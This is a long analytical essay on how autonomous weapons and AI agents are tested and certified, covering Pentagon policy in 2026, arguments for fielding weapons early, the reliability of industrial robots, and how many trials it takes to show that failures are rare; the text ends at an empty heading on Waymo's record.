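The remaining two assumptions are that parts which work separately will work together, and that a human can supervise the whole. Two agents may each produce a sensible plan, but the plans may conflict. When agents pass work to one another, their operator may lose track of what they are doing and have less time to step in. Richard and colleagues leave the question of how to restore human supervision to later research.

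To explain what goes wrong, they use the concept of an assurance case, taken from David Tate and colleagues (2016) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit centre that advises the Pentagon. An assurance case has three parts: a claim about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. Richard and colleagues say that for agents the weak part is the argument, because even a careful test with accurate results may give little reason to expect the same behaviour in service.

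They think testing could still support narrower claims if the methods mature, such as claims about a bounded mission, about hard limits that software enforces while the agent runs, or about how much results vary between runs. They would also set conditions under which test evidence expires. For example, an approval might lapse after a month or whenever the agent gains a new tool. A named person or office would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

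This is a stricter form of the defined-use argument, and probably the right one for agents. But the paper covers only command and control, the work of gathering information, planning and giving orders. It excludes classical machine learning and rule-based systems, so it doesn't apply to a drone with an ordinary image classifier. It also reviews testing methods without measuring how often any agent fails, so it can show that a system's reliability is unproven, but not that the system is unreliable.

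Command software can send a well-tested weapon to the wrong place. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that their records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. NOTUS does not say that AI chose the target, but testing the missile could not have prevented the error, since the missile may have worked perfectly. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain of software from detection to attack as a weapon in its own right. Testers would then have to define and validate a use for the chain as well as for the missile.

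### Certification in place of bans

Mary Cummings, a professor of engineering and former US Navy fighter pilot, wants much better testing but opposes a ban. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) argues that weapons often move too fast for people to supervise them meaningfully, so people must do their work beforehand, through what she calls "meaningful human certification". She asks governments to pay for physical test ranges and wants the United Nations, NATO and willing countries to agree on specific test protocols.

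She argues against a ban because the AI in a weapon may be the same AI that runs a household device or plans an airliner's route. This is a good reason not to ban the technology, but hardly anyone proposes that, and the proposals in Geneva are about weapons and their use. States can prohibit a use and leave the technology alone, as they did when they banned chemical weapons and kept their chemical industries.

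Her argument for physical ranges is better. Driverless cars developed serious and unexpected kinds of crash only after companies put them on real roads, so testers using simulation alone might never have found them. But the example also counts somewhat against her remedy. A test range is more realistic than a simulator, but testers still arrange the conditions, so a battlefield may well likewise produce failures that no range did. The June memorandum's planned AI test range may not be the physical range she wants, because the plan appears in a passage about computing facilities.

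Cummings considers generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, "highly unsuitable" for weapons. Part of her evidence is that GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored at most 53% on some tests of spatial reasoning. Several generations of models have replaced it, so the figure is weak evidence of current error rates. She is more convincing when she asks for proof that a model can do the particular task before anyone puts it in a weapon. She also notes that most AI in today's weapons still follows explicit rules, so armed forces have most of their experience with software that is easier to inspect.

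### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over who should decide whether a model is ready. Anthropic argued that today's most capable models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company wanted its contract to rule out that use, along with surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

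The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic made a claim about reliability, which better models could overturn, while Hegseth made a claim about authority. A weapon can be lawful in principle and still work badly, so his reply does not show that the models are good enough. One can reasonably hold that a government, not its supplier, should judge when a weapon is ready. But the government then has to do the testing, and the supplier's warning is still just as strong as evidence.

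A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions, and that Directive 3000.09 maintains this. The directive does not require a human in the loop, since it sets out how the Pentagon may approve fully autonomous weapons. If the official described current practice correctly, Anthropic's restriction on weapons would have had little effect on the Pentagon at first. The Pentagon would still have had a reason to object, since the restriction could constrain it later.

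Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. By October an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic, according to a headline carried alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The June memorandum also calls for contracts or other means to stop companies from blocking or disabling AI systems that American forces depend on. Without a supplier's veto, the Pentagon has to rely more on its own tests.

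### Whether enough testers remain

Cummings objects that the US government has significantly reduced its workforce for testing AI. The best-known cut was to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing independently of the services that buy the weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

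After the cut, the directive still requires the armed services to test their autonomous weapons, and the director's office still oversees them. The office sets standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes, judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards, and directs the collection of data after initial testing. It now has half as many people to do this, while the Pentagon is trying to field far more autonomous systems. Removing duplicated work could make up for some of the loss but seems unlikely to make up for all of it. According to the guidebook, autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from users towards designers, developers and testers.

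New organisations will take over some of the testing. At the end of September 2026 Hegseth ordered preparations for a military command devoted to autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that one Pentagon office will handle tests during development, and a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. Operators who test a weapon may learn about its faults quickly. But a task force that has to deploy weapons also has a reason to pass them, so an independent tester is useful. A Senate proposal would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests.

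Hegseth's counter-drone order shows how an army might speed up approvals without abandoning defined uses. Under the order, a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. This fits the argument for envelopes, provided someone competent decides what counts as a material change. The order goes further by requiring officials to grant interim approvals when tests point to "low or manageable risk", before the longer-term paperwork is complete. Commanders must also weigh the danger of waiting alongside the danger of using the weapon.

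## The case for fielding weapons early and correcting them in use

Hegseth's instruction to weigh the danger of waiting reflects a third view of autonomous weapons. On this view, an army at war should field a weapon after modest testing, see how it fails, and correct it faster than the enemy can adapt.

The argument starts from how quickly conditions change at the front. According to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), Hegseth complained in a speech that the Pentagon's support process cannot keep up with changes in warfare. Suppose the enemy introduces a new jammer every eight weeks, and each one makes a drone useless until its makers respond. The drone works 75% of the time if they respond in two weeks, but only 25% if they take six. By the time a twelve-week test programme approved the drone, the enemy would already have replaced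 the jammer it was tested against.

CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia keeps changing the navigation, communications, engines and tactics of the Geran, its version of the Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone. Russia tries changes in combat and standardises those that work, in a cycle of weeks. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes a slower Russian cycle, followed by production in large numbers. A test programme that lasts years would probably be too slow even for the slower cycle.

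The second step starts from the critics' own main premise, that nobody can list the conditions of combat beforehand. An enemy, for example, has no reason to show its best jammer before a war. If the premise is right, more testing will also miss some of the failures that matter, and only use will reveal them.

People also die while they wait for weapons that would protect them. Suppose 100 drones a month attack a town that has no defence against them. An interceptor that stops half of them is ready in March, but six more months of testing and improvement would let it stop 60%. Waiting until September lets through 300 drones that the early version would have stopped. The better interceptor stops only ten more a month, so it would need 30 months to make up for those 300, even if nobody ever improved the early one.

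Finally, cheap weapons can make individual failures tolerable. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants to "overwhelm the adversary with unmanned mass" (*Autonomous Warfare*). If each drone has a 20% chance of hitting a target, ten drones have an 89% chance of hitting it at least once. This assumes that the drones fail independently, which they won't if one decoy fools all ten.

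Firing more weapons makes up only for misses, however, and it makes wrong strikes more common. If one launch in 1,000 hits the wrong object, an army that fires 100 missiles a month can expect a wrong strike about every ten months, while one that launches 10,000 drones a month can expect ten every month.

### How Ukraine corrects its drones

A correction cycle might start when a front-line unit reports that its drones lose their radio link in a certain area. Engineers work out which frequencies the enemy is jamming and change the radio or its software. The unit then flies the new version and reports again.

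In Ukraine, engineers work inside military units and deal directly with private developers, constantly refining radio and fibre-optic control links, according to GIS Reports. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable, so radio jamming can't cut its link. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Ukraine Building Drone Industry Under Fire* says that grants, expert advice and quick trials in combat have shortened development from years to weeks. Defense Daily reports that instructors update drone courses as often as every two weeks.

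Some soldiers do part of the engineering themselves. The Pioneer's *How Ukraine's front line became a laboratory for drone innovation* describes a crew from the 127th Brigade that builds its own interceptors and looks for flaws in them while waiting for the next Shahed drones. Ukraine had few ways to stop Shaheds when they first appeared in autumn 2022.

These times are general descriptions rather than measured averages, and they often come from people with a stake in the system. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* gives a more exact case, from a trial of Anduril's Altius drone. The company says checks found a software fault that made a launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers fixed it, and an Altius flew two days later. Anduril also keeps engineers with units in Ukraine, and says it redesigned its Ghost drone as the Ghost X after the original struggled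 against Russian jamming.

The military benefit seems real. The Council on Foreign Relations credits Ukraine's recapture of 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) in five days of February 2026 largely to the growth of its drone operations. But this is weaker evidence for autonomous weapons, because radio and fibre-optic links serve drones flown by a pilot, who can tell within minutes whether a new link works. It may take far longer to learn whether new recognition software has started to confuse tractors with tanks.

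### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon adopted much of this view in its AI strategy of 9 January. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they slow fielding. The strategy sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It calls for feedback from operators "within days not years" and for the newest commercial AI models to be in use within 30 days of public release.

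Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the board's power appears to cover the directive's testing rules. But the strategy doesn't mention the directive, which has its own waiver procedure, so it is unclear whether the board could override it. The under secretary for research, who set up the board, is also one of the officials who review autonomous weapons before development.

The strategy's main claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI does not quite do what people intend. The claim may be true of an interceptor defending a town under attack, but the strategy applies it to everything from office software to drone swarms without estimating either risk for any of them.

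The counter-drone order of September 2026 is narrower and easier to defend. ExecutiveGov reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If an office has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's staff. A task force spokesman described the policy as "treating administrative delay as risk" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

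The order also requires officials to reuse test results from other services and agencies when commanders face the same threat. This avoids repeating tests, but the same threat can appear in different surroundings. A jammer that testers cleared for a desert base might interfere with aircraft at a base beside a civilian airport. The task force will keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments, which could help officials notice such differences if the records describe the surroundings of each test as well as the result.

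In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the armed forces' official procedure for deciding what to fire at. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes the revision as saying that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The revision also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and calls for ethical guidelines that it does not supply. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The quoted passage is a forecast of what the armed forces may need and does not authorise them to field anything.

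The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be a permanent organisation for this approach. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November under which the command should start work by 1 October 2027, led by a four-star officer. Its approved mission includes building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and adapting them. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* reports that the interim effort, Project Agincourt, will pair operators with entrepreneurs in "rapid adaptation cycles".

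A full combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo's signatories write that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law. A Senate staffer told Breaking Defense that the similar command in the Senate's bill should help the armed forces "go fast". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that the same bill would require a review process for autonomous weapons, so the bill's supporters evidently think review is still necessary when the armed forces move fast.

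Military Times reports that the administration asked for $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, which had $225 million the year before. With that much money, the group could buy very large numbers of drones before anyone had much experience of how they fail.

### Which failures lead to corrections

Anduril defends its failures in trials as a normal part of development. "We do fail… a lot," it told the Wall Street Journal, in a statement that Sherwood News quotes. It added that its method makes its critics' job easier and "That is a risk we accept." Anduril is referring to bad publicity, but soldiers and civilians near its weapons risk injury or death, and not all of them have had a chance to accept that risk.

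The company also cites the view that an "85 percent solution" today beats a perfect one that arrives too late. That depends on what the missing 15% is. A drone with 85% of the desired range is still useful, and its crew can plan around the shortfall, but one that identifies only 85% of its targets correctly could be disastrous in a town.

Outsiders also cannot easily check whether repeated failure is making the Altius more reliable. Anduril told Reuters that the drone had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not give the results, and Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed. To show that its corrections work, the company would need to publish failures per flight from before and after it made them, for flights under similar conditions.

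An army can learn from a failure only if somebody notices it, records it and reports it to someone who can fix the cause. This often happens when a drone misses its target. The pilot sees the tank drive away, the crew has lost a cheap drone, and everyone involved wants the next one to work. But if a drone loses its link and strikes a farmer's van behind enemy lines, its crew may never find out.

Partial feedback can be worse than none. Imagine a drone that attacks when its software is at least 90% confident it has found a tank. In 1,000 flights, it hits 400 tanks and five other vehicles. Its makers lower the threshold to 70%, and the next 1,000 flights hit 550 tanks and 30 other vehicles. If jamming hides the final moments of each flight, the units using the drones know only that 580 attacked something, up from 405. They report an improvement, which gives the makers a reason to lower the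 threshold again. Each reduction makes the drone more dangerous to civilians, while everyone involved believes it is getting better.

Failures must also be survivable, meaning that the army and the people nearby can withstand those that happen before the fix. In the earlier example of 10,000 launches a month, if the fix takes two weeks, the army launches roughly 5,000 more drones with the fault. At one wrong strike per 1,000 launches, that is about five more wrong strikes, even if somebody notices the first one immediately. The army could ground the drones while engineers work, but it would then lose the advantage of fielding them early.

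Fielding weapons too quickly can also backfire. War on the Rocks supports removing many of the old barriers but argues that soldiers will avoid an AI model if nobody has mapped how it fails. It reports that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating the strategy's main projects, and that the operational testing office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. This criticism is mainly about generative AI, not drones, but the whole approach has a related weakness. Correcting weapons in use requires people to collect and analyse failures, and they are often the same specialists who would have run the tests.

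### Human approval and uncrewed targets

People who favour early fielding can reply that an army could start with less dangerous uses. It could let software fly the drone and propose targets while a person approves each attack. If the software proposes 1,000 targets and the operator rejects 40, the army has a record of 40 apparent errors that killed no one. Engineers can study the images of the rejected targets and correct the software before anyone considers giving it more autonomy.

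This is a good reply, and probably the best way to gather evidence about recognition errors in real surroundings. It depends on operators checking each target, because an error they approve will look like a success. It also needs a working link to the operator, and one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy is that links can be jammed. It justifies early fielding only for what American policy calls semi-autonomous weapons, and doesn't show when operators could safely stop approving targets.

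The other reply is to start with targets that have nobody aboard, such as the Shahed drones that Ukraine's interceptors attack. A miss lets a Shahed through, which is serious, but the crew usually learns of it, and a mistaken attack on another drone damages only equipment. Tymochko, an interceptor developer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that sceptics had expected Russia to make the interceptors useless within a month. He credits the cycle of "action and counteraction" with advancing the technology.

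Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, told senators that there would be "different risk levels" for different kinds of autonomy. He gave the examples of clearing mines and intercepting hypersonic missiles in space, where a mistake is unlikely to harm bystanders. Even uses like these can cause harm. Sherwood News notes that an Anduril counter-drone system crashed during a test and started a 22-acre fire at a California airport, and an interceptor over a city could mistake a small aircraft for a drone.

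The case for early fielding is much stronger for interceptors than for drones that hunt vehicles, because interceptors' failures are easier to see and usually do less harm. Success against Shahed drones would not show that the same software could tell an army truck from a civilian one, so an army would need new evidence before using it to hunt vehicles.

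## Whether factory reliability carries over to other places

Industrial robots have a longer record than any other kind. The first one in a car plant took parts out of a die-casting machine in 1961. Their reliability should carry over to a street or a battlefield only to the extent that it comes from the robots themselves rather than from the factory.

In a machine-tending cell, an arm puts rough castings into a milling machine and takes out the finished parts. A shaped holder, called a fixture, keeps each casting in the same position, so the arm doesn't have to search for it. A fence keeps people out, so the arm doesn't have to predict what they will do. The lighting is constant, and a camera that checks the castings gets nearly the same picture each time. The arm repeats one program, and an engineer has already watched it run. If a casting is missing or crooked, a sensor stops the line,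 and a stopped arm is usually harmless.

The cell makes surprises rare, and the arm has a safe response to most of them, but the arm is no better at handling surprises than it was without the cell.

### What the arm contributes

The best-known measure of the arm on its own is position repeatability. ISO 9283, an international standard for testing industrial robots, defines it as how closely an arm's positions agree when it returns many times to the same commanded position from the same direction. Manufacturers' brochures give values between 0.01 and 0.1 mm, according to Robohub's *Measuring position repeatability of industrial robots* (2014). Ilian Bonev, the robotics professor who wrote the article, tested two arms by sending each one 30 times to each of three small spheres. He measured an average of 0.020 mm for a Fanuc arm, as specified, and 0.013 mm for an ABB arm specified at 0.010 mm.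 The Fanuc arm's figure rose to 0.040 mm in some orientations.

So the makers' figures are roughly right, at least for these two arms. But the standard test is highly structured. According to RoboDK, which makes robot software, the test uses five arm configurations, 30 times each, inside a cube within the robot's workspace.

Repeatability is also less useful outside a factory. ABB's *Product specification* (2021) for its IRB 1200 arm lists a version that repeats a straight path to within 0.02 mm, although that path can be 0.77 mm away from the programmed one. This hardly matters in a factory, because the error is nearly the same every time and an engineer can correct the program once. The correction works as long as the parts keep arriving in the same place. If a casting is 5 mm out of position, the arm will miss by 5 mm, however repeatable its movement is.

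Makers also advertise average times between breakdowns, often of tens of thousands of hours. These figures may leave out stoppages caused by a jammed gripper or a crooked casting, because the arm itself has not broken. If the average is 50,000 hours and breakdowns occur at a constant rate, an arm that runs 6,000 hours a year has an 89% chance of getting through the year without one. The arm itself should break down about as rarely in any other place that is about as clean, dry and free of shocks as the factory.

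### How reliably a robot stops

Engineers hold the safety controls, such as the switch that stops the arm when someone opens the gate, to a separate standard, ISO 13849. It has five performance levels, from a (the lowest) to e. A dangerous failure is one that can leave the protection not working, and it can hurt someone only if they then walk into the cell. At level d, dangerous failures occur between once in a million and once in ten million hours, according to Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*.

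The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, used to require level d together with a design that tolerates a single fault. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that a revision in February 2025 added the alternative of meeting a limit of 4.43 dangerous failures per ten million hours. That is one failure in about 2.3 million hours, or 258 years of continuous running. A company with 1,000 arms, each running 6,000 hours a year, could still expect two or three such failures a year across all the arms for each safety function that only just met the limit.

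These rates are achievable because the controls' task is simple. A gate switch has to detect whether a gate is open, and the right response is always to stop. A control that kept a drone from attacking buses would first have to recognise a bus, which people doubt the drone can do. Controls that cancel attacks outside a permitted area or time are closer to the gate switch.

The 2025 revision also raised the number of safety functions that makers must provide from a few to more than 20, according to Roberta Nelson Shea, who chaired the committee responsible and works for the robot maker Universal Robots (Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*). She adds that a robot cell doesn't need a fence if scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions protect people. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* says the required level now depends on the function.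 The default is level d for a protective stop, which a safety device triggers, and level c for an emergency stop.

Weak robots can have less reliable controls. An arm counts as Class I if its moving parts weigh at most 10 kg, it can't exceed 250 mm per second, and it can't press with more than 50 newtons. Ferraro and colleagues cite research at the University of Mainz in which 50 newtons was below the pain threshold for every part of the body studied. The controls of a Class I arm need to reach only level b, which allows 3 to 10 dangerous failures per million hours. The committee accepted this because a failure would do less harm, much as navies accept automatic guns at sea whose tests cannot cover everything.

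ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the revised standard, ties safety to the application rather than to the robot itself. It treats the robot as an "incomplete machine" and avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be validated as collaborative. An arm that is safe beside a worker while holding a sponge may be dangerous while holding a knife.

The standard also assumes that everyone near the robot is a working adult and that the public is kept away. It covers misuse that a maker can reasonably foresee and, since the revision, some cybersecurity. It excludes military uses, as does ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), which covers complete applications and cells. The maker of a military robot with the same parts therefore could not cite the standard as evidence that the robot was safe, though the exclusion doesn't show that it would be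 unsafe.

### Deaths when someone enters the cell

People can die when the cell's usual arrangements are suspended, for example during maintenance. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths found in a national census of fatal work injuries. In 32 of them, the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power. The descriptions mention maintenance in 24 cases (58.5%). Of the 17 that also specify the type of work, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

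A robot can be reliable at its task and still kill someone who is in the wrong place. In 1984 a robot arm struck and killed a worker who had entered a die-casting cell without shutting off the power. Another person was on top of a robot, looking for tools, when an injection-moulding machine started its next cycle. In both cases the machinery may well have been doing what its program required.

During maintenance, a person is inside the fence and the arm may have stopped partway through a movement. Clearing the jam can restart it. If a robot spends 5% of its time under maintenance, and the 17 deaths with no mention of maintenance all happened in normal operation, an hour of maintenance is about 27 times as deadly as an hour of production. The 5% is a made-up figure, and people spend much more time near the arm during maintenance, but the fence is there to keep people away from the arm during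 production.

Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that. Some of this increase may come from better records, since the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011. The total number of deaths also depends on definitions. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports that an earlier count by researchers at the same government institute found 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015.

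Neither count gives a failure rate, because nobody divided the deaths by the hours that American robots ran. Layne found about as many deaths in the later years as in the earlier ones, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot therefore probably fell, though worldwide installations are a rough guide to American use.

Nonfatal injuries are far more common. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims and found that the yearly number fell by 51%. They suggest that better standards may have helped, but they too lack figures for robot use. Many of the claims had little to do with robot error, since about 31% came from overexertion or from falls, slips and trips.

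Three-quarters of the Ohio claims involved people working with a robot in a shared space. This is not enough to show that fences work, because the researchers could not tell from the descriptions in 55% of cases whether the robot was caged, and they did not know how many people worked in each arrangement. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, a study of severe injuries reported to the American workplace safety regulator, recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities, since a system that detects a whole person may miss a hand.

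A factory's structured environment makes a robot's work reliable, but it does not make the robot harmless. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. Manufacturers had 96% of the accidents but, by the study's figures, only 89% of the industrial robots, which works out to about three times as many accidents per robot as elsewhere. Factory arms may be heavier and faster, or factories may report accidents more fully.

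### Removing the structure

When a robot picks mixed objects from a bin, no fixture holds the parts in place. The robot has to find a part in the heap, choose where to grip it and lift it without catching its neighbours. Failed grips are common but usually do little harm, because the robot can try again. If it succeeds on 95% of first attempts and can detect an empty gripper, a second attempt raises the success rate to 99.75%, provided that the two attempts are independent. They aren't independent if the part is too shiny for the camera, since the second attempt is then likely to fail for the same reason. Retrying also requires the robot to notice the failure, and an empty gripper is much easier to detect than one holding the wrong part.

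Recycling plants can tolerate mistakes of this kind, because a missed bottle makes the sorted material slightly less pure but doesn't stop the plant. ITPro's *The rise of the robot*, from about 2020, describes a plant with 14 robots that pick items out of mixed waste. Their maker says they work at least twice as fast as people and much more accurately, but the article gives no error rate.

Mobile robots move around and often work without a fence. They account for 7 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study and about 6% of the Ohio claims. This may mean that they are safer or only that there were fewer of them. Some of their accidents resemble those in fenced cells. A laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a person who was removing debris from it. In Ohio, a wheel of an automated vehicle ran over the hand of a worker who had reached under it for a safety switch.

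A warehouse owner can train everyone who encounters the robots. Outside the warehouse, nobody has that control, although driverless-car companies regain some of it by using detailed maps and limiting their service areas. The US National Safety Council says that safety-related robots for changeable places such as construction sites and mines need longer development and testing, and that only large companies can currently use them.

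Makers of humanoid robots hope to avoid rearranging the surroundings, because a robot shaped like a person could use spaces and tools designed for people. But in early factory trials, much of the work area has still been arranged for the robots. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, humanoids made by the American company Figure loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. Success at this job shows that a humanoid can do some of a factory arm's work, but it is weak evidence of how reliably one would work in places without fixtures. Cutting the power is also less safe with a two-legged robot than with an arm on a fixed base, because the robot may fall on someone.

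The most direct tests of whether skill carries over use learned policies, which are programs trained on examples to turn camera images into movements. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared several of them, with 50 trials for each model and task when the objects were new. ACT, a model with no broad training before it learned the task, cleaned dishes successfully 86% of the time in the standard setting, but only about 12% of the time when the dishes were unfamiliar and randomly placed.

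But π0, a model first trained on a wide range of robot data, fell only from 85% to 81% on the same task. Testing only in the standard setting would have made the two models look equally good. Two other broadly trained models lost just one or two percentage points.

This is good evidence that some reliability can come from the robot itself and carry over to new surroundings. But on harder tasks, such as unzipping a bag and folding shorts, even the best model tested, π0, succeeded only about 40% of the time.

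*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) found lower success rates for ACT even under controlled lighting. Its testers ran more than 800 attempts of 90 seconds each, using seven models and two identical light boxes. ACT succeeded in nine of 50 trials (18%) on familiar versions of the tasks and three of 40 (8%) on unfamiliar ones. Both rates are too low for any factory, and the difference between them could be partly chance.

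*π0.5* (2025) tested a learned policy, a successor to π0, in three real homes that were absent from its training data. The developers say the robots consistently succeeded at putting dishes in sinks, items in drawers and clothes in laundry baskets. A factory arm with a fixed program could not have done this. But three homes are too few to show how often the policy would fail across a city, and nobody in them was trying to make the robots fail.

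### Who clears the fault

Success rates that sound high can still be poor when a robot repeats a step many times. If a step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the calculation used earlier for dropped brackets gives a probability of about 37% for 1,000 steps without a failure. For other rates it gives:

| Success rate per step | Average number of steps per failure | Probability of 1,000 steps without a failure |
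|---|---|---|
| 81% | About 5 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 100 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 100,000 | 99% |

A robot that succeeds at 99.9% of its steps is easily reliable enough for a factory. It fails on average once every 1,000 steps, which is a little over eight hours if each step takes 30 seconds. If a worker needs two minutes to clear the fault, the factory loses about 0.4% of its production time. One worker could look after 100 such robots and spend less than half the shift clearing faults.

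A robot with π0's 81% success rate on unfamiliar dishes, working at the same speed, would need help about every two and a half minutes. A worker who took two minutes to clear each fault would have little time for anything else, so the robot would save little labor.

Part of what people call a factory robot's reliability therefore comes from the workers who clear its faults. A company that measured only the robot cell's output would be measuring the robot and these workers together. The deaths during unjamming and troubleshooting suggest that clearing faults is some of the most dangerous work in the plant.

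Now suppose that nobody can reach the robot and it stops at its first fault. With the same 99.9% success rate, it would complete about 632 of its 1,000 steps on average. A robot inspecting a pipe on the seabed might be in this position, and its owner would have to pay for a much better robot or accept that many missions will end early.

Failures are harder to correct in an armed drone than in a factory robot. Its crew can repair it between flights, but nobody can free a stuck control surface or clean a lens in the air, and jamming may stop the operator from helping with other problems. Some failures also don't stop the drone. If a robot arm drops a casting, a worker can pick it up off the floor, but a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank may carry out the rest of the attack correctly and hit the bus.

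Armed forces can reproduce some of the factory's arrangements, as they do for the automatic guns on ships. But they can't make the enemy present each target in the same position under the same light. The enemy will try to do the opposite, so a recognition rate measured with cooperative targets shouldn't be assumed to hold in combat without new evidence. The reliability of the arm's motors and the camera's electronics is more likely to carry over, if the army protects them from moisture and heavy shaking.

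## How many trials it takes to show that failures are rare

New evidence about a weapon's reliability usually comes from trials. The rarer the failure testers want to rule out, the more trials they need, and the number soon becomes very large.

Suppose a weapon fails with probability p in each engagement, and testers run n engagements that have no effect on one another. The probability that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none fails, testers can ask how high p could be before such a clean record became implausible. By convention, they draw the line at 5%:

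(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 30 engagements without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 10%. After 300 it is about 1%, and after 3,000 about 0.1%.

A short record without failures is therefore weak evidence that a weapon is reliable. A weapon that fails in 5% of engagements still has a 21% chance of completing 30 without a failure. Even a good weapon is unlikely to complete a long test without failing. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the chance of 300 successes in a row is only 22%, so testers would usually be unable to show that the rate is below 1%. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7 divided by the number of engagements, so testers would then need about 474 engagements to show that the rate is below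 1%.

### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover it.

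That is the smallest of their totals, because it assumes a perfect record. The others are much larger:

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate (no failures at all) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
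| The rate is 20% below the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the second row depends on how much a count of deaths varies by chance. If testers expect x deaths, the 95% interval is about 1.96 × √x on either side. For that margin to be 20% of x, x must be about 96 (1.96/0.2, squared). At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The mileage in the third row gives testers an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement if it is real. A 50% chance would take only 5 billion miles.

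Large improvements are much easier to prove than small ones. In RAND's formula, the miles needed are proportional to (1 − A)/A², where A is the improvement over human drivers. Showing an 80% improvement takes 1/64 as many miles as showing a 20% improvement, though the formula is less accurate when only a few failures are expected. Showing a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles.

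Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. In her testimony to Congress, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) said that nobody had a proven, practical way to determine safety before widespread use. She recommended low-risk pilot studies in constrained places, with companies sharing data on their mileage and crashes.

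### What Waymo's record shows

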